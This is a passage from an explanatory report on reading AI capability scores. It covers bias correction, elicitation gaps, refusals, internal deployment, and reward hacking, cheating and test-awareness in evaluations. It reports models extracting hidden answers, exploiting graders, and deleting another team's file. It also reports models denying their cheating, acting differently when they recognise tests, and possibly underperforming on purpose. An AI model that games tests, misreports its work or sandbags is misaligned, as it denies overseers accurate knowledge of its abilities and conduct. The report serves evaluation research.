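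### Checking estimates by prediction

Researchers check capability estimates by using them to predict scores left out of the calculation. Ho and colleagues divided their scores into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores. Replacing their curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% worked about as well (87%), so the curve's exact shape matters little for this purpose.

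Testing predictions also guards against models that fit the existing data too closely. Hardy and colleagues compared six ways of relating questions to underlying skills. The most flexible one fit best by a standard measure but was among the worst at predicting answers the team had left out. A simpler version, with one general skill and a separate, unrelated skill for each benchmark, predicted them much better.

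In a harder test, Kearns held out the highest 20% of scores on each of his 19 tasks in turn. He estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to learn how it related to those capabilities, and then predicted the held-out scores. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions based on model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The much larger improvement over predictions based on model size is better evidence that scores on other tasks help predict a missing one.

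None of these checks would detect a bias that affects all of a developer's scores. If a developer inflates every result by the same amount, its published scores will still predict its left-out scores well. Detecting the bias requires leaving out a whole source. For example, a researcher could estimate capability from developers' launch-day results, then use those estimates to predict independent results published later. The average error would show the bias, and the spread of the errors would show whether the stated uncertainty was realistic.

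Later results can also show whether a trend has changed. Ho and colleagues projected the trend up to September 2024 forward and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when developers introduced reasoning models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes a similar test that fits the model to an older copy of the data and compares its forecasts with later releases.

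The worked example can be tested in the same way. Suppose a new independent test also has a standard deviation of 4. With the bias term, the forecast for its result is 151.3, with a standard deviation of 5.0 once the test's own error is included. Without the bias term, the forecast is 154.8, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A result of 148 would be about 2.3 times as probable under the first forecast as under the second. This likelihood ratio is weak evidence, but ratios from separate releases multiply if their errors are independent. Ten releases with a typical ratio of 2 would favour the bias term by about 1,000 to 1.

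## How do economists and epidemiologists correct reports that respond to behaviour?

To correct a source's bias, a reader first has to measure it, which is harder when the bias changes with people's incentives. Economists have faced this problem because governments want their economies to look strong, and epidemiologists have faced it because sick people are more likely than healthy people to get tested. Researchers in both fields have measured the bias by comparing the reports with a second source of data that the behaviour did not affect.

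### Official growth figures and light at night

Governments produce their own growth figures, and strong growth helps them stay in power. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported gross domestic product (GDP) with satellite readings of light at night, which increase with economic activity and are hard for governments to falsify. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the same title.

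Light is a rough measure of GDP, and some countries are brighter than others at the same level of income. Martinez therefore asked whether a given increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. The core of the regression is

ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(light) + country effect + year effect

The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect every country at once, such as a new satellite. Because GDP and light are in logarithms, a is an elasticity, the percentage increase in reported GDP that goes with a 1% increase in light. If the autocracy measure runs from 0 for a full democracy to 1 for a full autocracy, the elasticity is a in full democracies and a + c in full autocracies. With invented values of 0.30 for a and 0.105 for c, a 10% increase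 in light goes with reported growth of about 3% in a full democracy and about 4% in a full autocracy. Before rounding, the autocracy's reported growth is about 35% higher.

Martinez's actual estimate is also about 35%. An autocracy whose economy grew by 2% in a year would typically report 2.7%. Over 21 years, a true increase of 52% would be reported as 75%.

The regression compares autocracies with democracies, so it cannot detect exaggeration common to both. If democracies overstate their growth by 5%, autocracies overstate theirs by about 42%. The size of the estimate also depends on the data and method. Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), in a draft revised in April 2018, used data from 179 countries up to 2008 and estimated that the most autocratic regimes overstated growth by 15% to 30%.

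#### Other explanations for the gap

The 2018 draft finds that differences in economic structure, urbanization, access to electricity and the concentration of activity in a few places do not explain the gap. Such differences could make growth in autocracies produce less light, for example if it came from different industries or from cities that are already bright. Differences in income and statistical capacity, which might lead to honest mistakes by weak statistical offices in poor countries, do not explain the gap either.

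These tests cannot rule out a difference that nobody measured. Where and when the gap appears is stronger evidence of manipulation. In the draft, the gap appears in government spending and investment, where the figures depend on the government's own information. It does not appear in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in household consumption, which surveys can check. The gap is wider in the year before an election and in years when the satellite data suggest low growth. The published article likewise concludes that the gap is larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker constraints.

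In one of the draft's tests, governments have two opposed incentives, as AI developers do. The International Development Association, part of the World Bank, gives grants and cheap loans to countries with incomes below a threshold. A poor country's government may want to report strong growth to its citizens, but it also has a reason to keep its reported income below that threshold. Among countries that initially qualified, autocracies showed the excess growth only after their income had passed the threshold. Honest measurement error would be unlikely to start at that point.

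The method is less informative about individual governments. Some economists find that China exaggerates its growth, while others find no manipulation or even understatement. Dividing China's reported growth by 1.35 would correct it only if China exaggerated as much as the average autocracy.

### Infections and voluntary tests

Reports can be biased even when nobody wants to mislead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with symptoms were more likely to get tested, so infection was more common among those tested than in the population. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) corrected England's routine test results using REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of people whether or not they had symptoms.

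An odds ratio can express the bias in who gets tested. It is the odds that an infected person gets tested divided by the odds that an uninfected person does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 routine tests (10%) are positive, and infection multiplies the odds of being tested by five. If infected people had been no more likely to get tested, there would have been only about 20 positive results alongside the 900 negative ones. The prevalence, the share of the population that is infected, is therefore about 20 in 920, or 2.2%.

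When few people get tested, the general rule is

odds of infection in the population ≈ odds of infection among those tested / odds ratio

The answer depends heavily on the odds ratio. With a ratio of 20 instead of five, the same 10% of positive tests would imply a prevalence of about 0.6%. The rule fails when testing is common. If half of all uninfected people took a test, an odds ratio of five would mean that only 83% of infected people took one, and the prevalence would be about 6%. Nicholson and colleagues' full model avoids this error by also using the total number of tests and the population size.

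#### How the survey measures the bias

In a hypothetical region of a million people, the random survey finds that 2% are infected, which means 20,000 people are infected and 980,000 are not. If routine testing produces 960 positive results and 9,800 negative ones, it has reached 4.8% of the infected people and 1% of the others. The odds ratio for being tested, comparing infected with uninfected people, is about five.

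The survey alone was too small to give precise local figures. In the three survey rounds that the team compared most closely, it tested between 248 and 2,387 people in each local authority, while routine testing covered between 1,117 and 42,458. If 3 of 300 people test positive, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. So Nicholson and colleagues used the survey to estimate the odds ratio for each of nine large regions, then applied that ratio to the routine tests in each local authority in that region. They allowed the ratio to change only gradually over time and included its uncertainty in the final estimates.

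To check the method, they compared the corrected estimates with the survey's local results, which they had not used in the correction. In five survey rounds, the average error was never more than 0.08 percentage points. When they left out one round and relied on the odds ratios from other periods, the estimates for that round became less precise, but the average error was still only 0.05 points. This is good evidence that the bias was similar within each region and changed slowly. It is weaker evidence that the survey itself was unbiased, because the local results came from the same survey as the regional ones. People who declined to take part may have differed from those who agreed in ways that the survey's weighting did not fully correct.

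*Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance*, a later paper by other researchers, uses the corrected figures as its local estimates of prevalence.

### Why more data did not fix the vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a large sample can replace a second source. It examined three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The true figure was known quite accurately because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, counted the doses.

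| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Overestimate in May 2021 (percentage points) | Random sample with a similar typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | 4.2 | 140 |

The last column uses the rule that a random sample of n people has a typical error of about 50/√n percentage points when roughly half the population is vaccinated. For nine people, that error is about 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the equivalent sample for Delphi–Facebook was fewer than 10 people in April 2021. By the usual formula, a survey of 250,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the survey appeared very precise even though it was 17 points off. The CDC's count may also have been slightly off, but a 5% error in it would still leave an overestimate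 of between 14 and 20 points.

Bradley and colleagues explain the result by splitting the error into three factors:

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × s

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, s is the standard deviation of the answers in the population (about 0.5 when half the people are vaccinated), and r is the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey. With 250,000 respondents out of about 255 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of 0.005 gives an error of 8 percentage points. Random sampling keeps r close to zero, but when people choose whether to respond, r can stay above zero no matter how many do.

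Adjusting for known differences between respondents and the population helped only partly. Even after weighting, the Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census survey did adjust for education and race, but it still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May.

The two large surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccinations as well as the level, because their errors were only a few points in January and grew over the following months. Their rankings of the states in March also matched the CDC's poorly, scoring 0.31 and 0.26 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Developers' scores could mislead readers about progress in the same way if the pressure to exaggerate grows from one release to the next.

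### Would the same corrections work for AI?

#### A source the developer cannot influence

Independent reruns are the closest equivalent of satellite readings for AI, but developers have more influence over them. Training a model on a public benchmark raises both the developer's score and the independent one, so comparing the two does not reveal the training. Tests with new, unpublished questions are less vulnerable to this. Outsiders often need the developer's permission to test a version of the model without safeguards for dangerous skills, so the developer can influence whether an independent measurement exists. Computing capacity is harder to disguise, but it is a better guide to how much a company uses its models than to what they can do.

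#### Cases that both sources measure

The correction also needs enough cases where both sources measured the same thing. Donahue's comparison of thousands of AI scores found only 15 benchmarks with enough results from both developers and independent testers. Testers also tend to choose popular public benchmarks, so the gap between developers' and testers' scores on those benchmarks may not apply to a developer's other results.

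Nicholson and colleagues also applied a bias estimated in one place to results from another, but they applied a region's estimate to districts within it and had local survey data to check the result. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to rerun a random sample of a developer's published results. The average gap between the published and rerun results would then apply to all of that developer's published results, though still not to the ones it withheld.

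#### A bias that stays the same or changes with something visible

The bias in a developer's reported scores can change suddenly. In its ARC-AGI-3 comparison, OpenAI switched harnesses between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a correction based on Sol's score would have missed the 37 points the new harness added to Astra's.

If developers always disclosed the harness, and independent testers ran enough models on each kind of harness, readers could estimate a separate correction for each kind. They could not correct for unreported attempts this way, because they would not know how many there were and therefore which correction to apply.

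#### Measuring the effect of incentives

To measure how a developer's bias responds to incentives, a reader needs results from the same developer under different incentives. One way is to compare two skills of the same model, as in this invented example:

| | Skill that attracts customers | Skill that triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's score | 83 | 56 |
| Independent score | 80 | 60 |
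| Gap | +3 | −4 |

If the independent scores are accurate, the developer overstates the first skill by 3 points and understates the second by 4. If weak elicitation makes both independent scores 2 points too low, the developer overstates the first by only 1 point and understates the second by 6. The difference between the two biases is 7 points in both cases. The satellite study has the same advantage, because light can be an inaccurate measure of GDP as long as its relationship to true GDP is the same in autocracies and democracies.

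But the independent tester's error may differ between the two skills, because a released model is more likely to refuse dangerous requests than commercial ones. If refusals make the independent score for the dangerous skill 6 points too low, the true level is 66, and the developer has understated it by 10 points rather than the 4 shown in the table.

Two skills can also differ for reasons unrelated to incentives, such as how much their scores depend on the harness. Comparing the same skill before and after a change in incentives avoids this problem. A new law or a funding round would be useful for this if its timing did not depend on the model's capability. Crossing a capability threshold does depend on capability, so a change in the developer's scores at that point could reflect a real change in the model. Independent scores on both sides of the threshold would help to distinguish a real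 change from a change in reporting, much as the satellite readings did for countries that passed the aid threshold.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Martinez had up to about 4,000 yearly observations, from 184 countries over 22 years. Suppose the gap between a developer's score and an independent one varies by about 6 points from release to release, and a stronger incentive adds 3 points to it. A researcher would need about 63 releases with a strong incentive and 63 with a weak one, all with scores from both sources, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison had eight models. Pooling results from several developers would help to reach that number, but the estimate would then describe the average developer, and one company could respond differently to the same incentive.

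## What does a score mean if the model was held back, refused or cheated?

An AI model that solves a hard problem without cheating or a lucky guess has shown that it can solve that problem, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that has the skill can still fail because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a short time limit, or because it refused to try. So even an accurately reported score needs interpreting, and for dangerous skills the important claim is usually that the tests found nothing alarming.

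### How much a failure proves

Let p be the prior probability that a model has some skill, and let e be the probability that the test would bring the skill out if the model had it. If models without the skill always fail, then

probability that the model is capable although it failed = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the prior probability that a model has the skill is 30%. Out of 100 such models, 70 lack the skill and fail the test. If elicitation works on capable models 90% of the time, 3 capable models also fail, so the probability that a failing model is capable is 3/73, or 4%. If elicitation works only half the time, 15 capable models fail, and the probability rises to 15/85, or 18%.

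Outsiders rarely know e, but there are signs that it is often well below 1. Testers call the shortfall between a model's measured performance and its capability the elicitation gap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked for its causes in earlier studies and in hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did during a test. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was.

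Their case study was τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on airline customer service. Its strictest score counts only the tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered that score by nearly 50%.

Scores also depend on computing time. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that agents on cybersecurity tasks keep improving as testers let them use more tokens, with each tenfold increase bringing a similar gain. A failure is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do with a hundred times the budget. Outside testers often cannot afford to test with larger budgets. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the cost of large security tests is becoming prohibitive, and that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

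#### Why repeating a weak test adds little

If a test brings out a skill only half the time, running it again helps when the failures are bad luck, but not when the method is unsuitable for the model, because it will then fail every time. The table compares the two cases, starting from the same 30% prior. In the last column, the method never works on 40% of capable models and works five times in six on the others, so its success rate on the first attempt is still one in two.

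| Failed attempts | Probability that the model is capable, if failures are bad luck | Probability if the method suits only some models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 1% | 15% |
| 20 | below 0.1% | 15% |

In the last column, the second attempt provides nearly all the information that can be gained by repeating the same method. Switching to another method helps more. If a new method would work on half of the capable models that the old one misses, a single failure with it lowers the probability that the model is capable from 15% to 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was a failure that repetition wouldn't fix, because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning on every run.

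### Why a developer might test gently

A developer largely decides how large e is for its own models. It has a reason to keep trying new prompts and tools until something works if it wants a high score to advertise, but to stop at the first failure if a high score would trigger expensive safeguards.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and five elicitation methods each have an independent 40% chance of bringing it out if it exists. If the model has the skill, a developer that tries all five methods will find it 92% of the time. If all five fail, the probability that the model has the skill falls to 3%. If a developer stops after one method fails, the probability falls only to 20%. Both developers can truthfully report that they found no dangerous capability. A reader who doesn't know how many methods the developer tried, and thinks the two kinds of developer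 are equally common, should put the probability at about 13%.

No outsider seems to have shown publicly that a developer weakened a test to stay below a capability threshold. That is not very reassuring, because deliberately weak testing leaves little trace and looks the same as testing rushed to meet a deadline. OpenAI provided some evidence against the suspicion when it placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cybersecurity level even though the rating delayed parts of the release. A company determined to avoid thresholds would have been unlikely to do that.

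Developers' published policies do little to answer this question. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which describe their thresholds and safeguards. They used 65 criteria, taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. On the criteria for analysing and evaluating risk, the median was 17%, and a framework that combined the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would have reached only 39%. Developers often defined unacceptable risk with words such as "severe" and gave no measurable condition.

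These scores rate what companies promised in writing, and a company may test more thoroughly than its policy requires. Some of the frameworks may also have improved since. But documents as vague as those Stelling and colleagues describe are little help in estimating e for a given developer.

### Refusals, and scores before and after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may refuse the tasks in a test of dangerous skills. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, where a model declines outright, from soft ones, where it stops working on the task without explanation. They draw on research involving the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Testers who score only the outcome count both kinds of refusal as failures, which lowers the measured capability.

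Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 hacking tasks, solves 48 and refuses the other 20. Its score is 48%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 48%, if it could have solved none of the refused tasks, to 68%, if it could have solved them all. Assuming that the refused tasks were as hard as the rest gives 60%. That assumption is doubtful, because a model may be most likely to refuse the most harmful tasks, which may also be the hardest.

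Testers can avoid the guesswork if the developer gives them a version with fewer safeguards. AISI tests models with the developers' cybersecurity classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) switched off, so that it can measure the underlying capability. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a version OpenAI called "railfree".

A developer that publishes only the score with safeguards in place leaves readers unable to tell a model that cannot do something from one that will not. Two invented models show the difference:

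| | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 5% |
| Model B | 6% | 5% |

Ordinary users would get about as little help from A as from B, but anyone who bypassed A's safeguards, or stole the model and removed them, would have a capable hacking tool. The first column also shows how much depends on the safeguards, and therefore how hard the developer should have tried to break them. Publishing only that column would overstate what the public can do with model A.

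### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers sometimes apply safeguards without claiming that a model has the dangerous skill. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined that the model required them, because it could no longer clearly rule out the need. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating less than four weeks later.

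A precautionary declaration literally means only that the model did not fail the developer's tests convincingly enough to dismiss the risk. This can happen because the model is capable or because the tests were too easy or too few. The developer's incentives are mixed. A declaration brings delays and restrictions, so a company is unlikely to make one if it is confident that the model lacks the skill. But a declaration also earns the company credit for caution, suggests to customers that the model is powerful, and saves the cost of a conclusive test.

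Suppose a developer says "cannot rule out" for 90% of models that have the skill and for 40% of those that lack it. The statement then raises a prior of 40% to 60%, whereas an outright acknowledgement raised the same prior to 91% in the earlier example. The more freely a developer makes precautionary declarations, the less readers learn about the model from each one. The decision not to make one becomes informative, and in this example it lowers the probability to 10%.

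OpenAI's later wording is firmer. In the system card for its two November 2026 models, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level, and finds that GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach it. These differing ratings are better evidence than a blanket precautionary rating, because they show that OpenAI's process does not give every strong model the same result. The ratings don't establish how close Sol came to High, or whether OpenAI tested both models equally hard.

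### When a success is not honest

Success proves capability only if the model did the task. AI agents often get the score another way, such as by looking up the answer or tampering with the grader, which is known as reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues list reward hacking and looking up benchmark answers among the main reasons scores overstate capability. In the most extreme example in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by forcing every test to report a pass.

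Let s be the probability that a capable model records a success, and c the probability that an incapable one records a success by cheating without being caught. Then

probability that the model is capable after a recorded success = ps / [ps + (1 − p)c]

If the prior probability that a model is capable is 30% and s is 90%, a success proves the model is capable when c is zero. If incapable models pass by cheating 30% of the time, c is 30% and a success raises the probability only to 56%. If reviewers catch nine in ten of those cheats, c falls to 3% and a success raises the probability to 93%.

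#### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR used its usual software tasks to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The test shows how much such an estimate can depend on how cheating is treated. According to METR (2026), Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

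| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the standard method. The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest. By the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to time horizons, that gap corresponds to about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. This conversion is only rough, because horizons this long are far outside the range of the data behind the formula.

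Each way of scoring cheated attempts makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it could not cheat. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives 40%, which is right if the model would have failed all 30 honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which is right if it would have solved them all. Leaving them out gives about 57%, which is right if it would have solved them at the same rate as the other 70.

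The last assumption is the hardest to believe, because an agent has more reason to cheat on a task it cannot do. For Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits this pattern, in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein and opened a colleague's file after a checking tool had rejected seven of its designs. METR's standard method suits agents that cheat as a last resort, since they would probably have failed anyway, but it underestimates the capability of agents that cheat at the first opportunity. A tester can tell the two apart by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again.

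METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Using this prior information was sensible, but it means that METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion and that some of the evidence came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says this did not change any of its conclusions.

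Cheating does not always distort a score this much. *Every Model Cheats* cites an audit of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, which found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) involved cheating, such as finding published solutions. Counting that share of successes as failures would lower a score of 50% to about 48%. Time horizons are more sensitive to cheating because the estimate for a strong model depends on a few long tasks.

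#### Catching it

AISI looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted part of a simulated network. It examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all of them tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's rates are lower bounds because the language model it used to search the records may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

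The rate at which models try to cheat does not show how often cheating inflates scores. Staff at AISI also read the records by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know no undetected cheating has raised a published figure. Asking the models whether they cheated cannot replace this check, because they did not reliably admit to it and their written reasoning often did not mention it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time. A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had found that models exploited the scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked. The two organisations used different models and tests, so the contrast may not be a trend.

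A capability score is therefore more trustworthy if the tester says how it looked for cheating and how it counted the cases it found.

### How often models cheat, by developer

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and describes an agent that was asked to free space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

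CheatBench tests some of the same models with stronger temptations. Its designers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, gave agents difficult assignments where the context made clear that they should do their own work, then left a clue to a forbidden shortcut. The overall rate is the average of ten categories. Nine record cheating attempts, and the tenth measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinions.

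| Model | Developer | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 75% |
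| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 78% |

Both tests put Opus 5.5 far below Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, so that difference is probably real, but smaller differences may not be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the two tests rank the bottom two models in opposite order. A model's developer is a poor guide to its rate, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has its own incentive, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

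The table's cheating rates for the earlier and later versions of Astra, 47% and 0.8%, come from different tests, so they can't show that OpenAI reduced its cheating. How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of CheatBench's tedious calculations and in none of its programming tasks. Even Opus 5.5, the best model overall, cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks.

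The wording of a task also affects how often agents cheat. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task, asking agents to show their ability against other players instead of to beat the best chess programs, cheating fell sharply. Explicitly telling agents to do their own work could also reduce cheating substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more under one such reminder.

For these reasons, a reader can't just subtract a model's cheating rate from its capability scores. If an agent cheats 60% of the time, that is a good reason to ignore its score until someone has checked the logs. A 1% rate is a weaker reason to skip the check, since Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that the agent passed up the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

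### Models that recognise tests

Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that reduced how often o3 secretly withheld or distorted relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the improvement might partly reflect models getting better at recognising evaluations. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

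Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and 20% of the others. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will observe misbehaviour about 2% of the time, but the rate in real use could be ten times as high. Running the same test more times would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

Models that recognise a test don't always behave better, however. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less often than the rest. That result covers only stated suspicions, and thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests without saying so. Similarly, METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less than Sol, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour.

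The danger for capability scores is that a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's trends report by the law firm CMS, states that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 considered underperforming on a capability test and then answered honestly. Evidence on detecting deliberate underperformance is mixed, and no method yet lets a tester rule it out.

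Even a small chance of sandbagging limits how far failed tests can lower the probability that a model is capable. The earlier example used a test that brings out a skill nine times in ten and a 30% prior that the model has the skill. If 5% of capable models would deliberately fail every version of that test, one failure leaves a 6% probability that the model is capable, compared with 4% without sandbagging. Repeated failures can never bring that probability below about 2%.

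## Can outsiders tell what a developer is using internally?

Outsiders often can't test a company's most capable model. Staff may use it to write code or run experiments months before customers see it, and outsiders can't detect this from the scores of the company's public models. Most of the evidence on internal use comes from the company itself, so outsiders have to consider the company's incentives, as they would when judging a score it reports.

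### The states a model can be in

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model the developer uses for sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can use the model too. This broader definition is more practical because a developer rarely stops using a model when it starts selling it.

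| State | Who uses the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Only the people who train and test it | Outsiders rarely know at the time |
| Limited internal use | A restricted group of staff | An unnamed OpenAI model, mid-2026 |
| Wide internal use | Staff across the company | Claude Mythos Preview, from February 2026 |
| Selected customers | Approved outside organisations | GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 |
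| Public | Anyone who signs up or pays | GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026 |
| Withdrawn | Nobody outside, though staff may continue | Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 |

The same model can be deployed in two ways at once. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to secure its own training infrastructure and also offered it to approved customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners with some safeguards lifted.

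Developers can also withdraw models after release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that Anthropic pulled both forms after the United States imposed export controls. Later versions of Fable have since appeared.

The boundary between training and use is the hardest to place. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff can go from trying a model to depending on it without a single moment of deployment. A company could therefore honestly give any of several dates for the start of internal use.

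### How long models stay inside before release

The table lists the better-documented delays between the first known internal use or testing and public release.

| Model | First known internal use or testing | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Six months of safety work before release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | None by late June 2026 | Over 4 months |
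| OpenAI's unnamed long-running model | By about 20 May 2026 | None by 20 July 2026 | Over 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | Planned for October, then shelved | Open-ended |

Only the Mythos entry starts from a date the company gave for internal use. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4, which covers safety research and testing and may not have included everyday use. Astra's delay runs from the day OpenAI announced a pause in some internal activities involving the model, so those activities must have started earlier. The evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra is a September 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal safety tests.

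Mythos Preview reached selected partners on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written in June, notes that the model was still not public after four months. So the delay is either six weeks or more than four months, depending on whether release to partners counts.

#### Cases the table must miss

The table leaves out every model that a company used and never mentioned. It also leaves out models that a company never releases but uses to make cheaper products. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected developers to train a large model, withhold it, and sell smaller models trained to imitate it.

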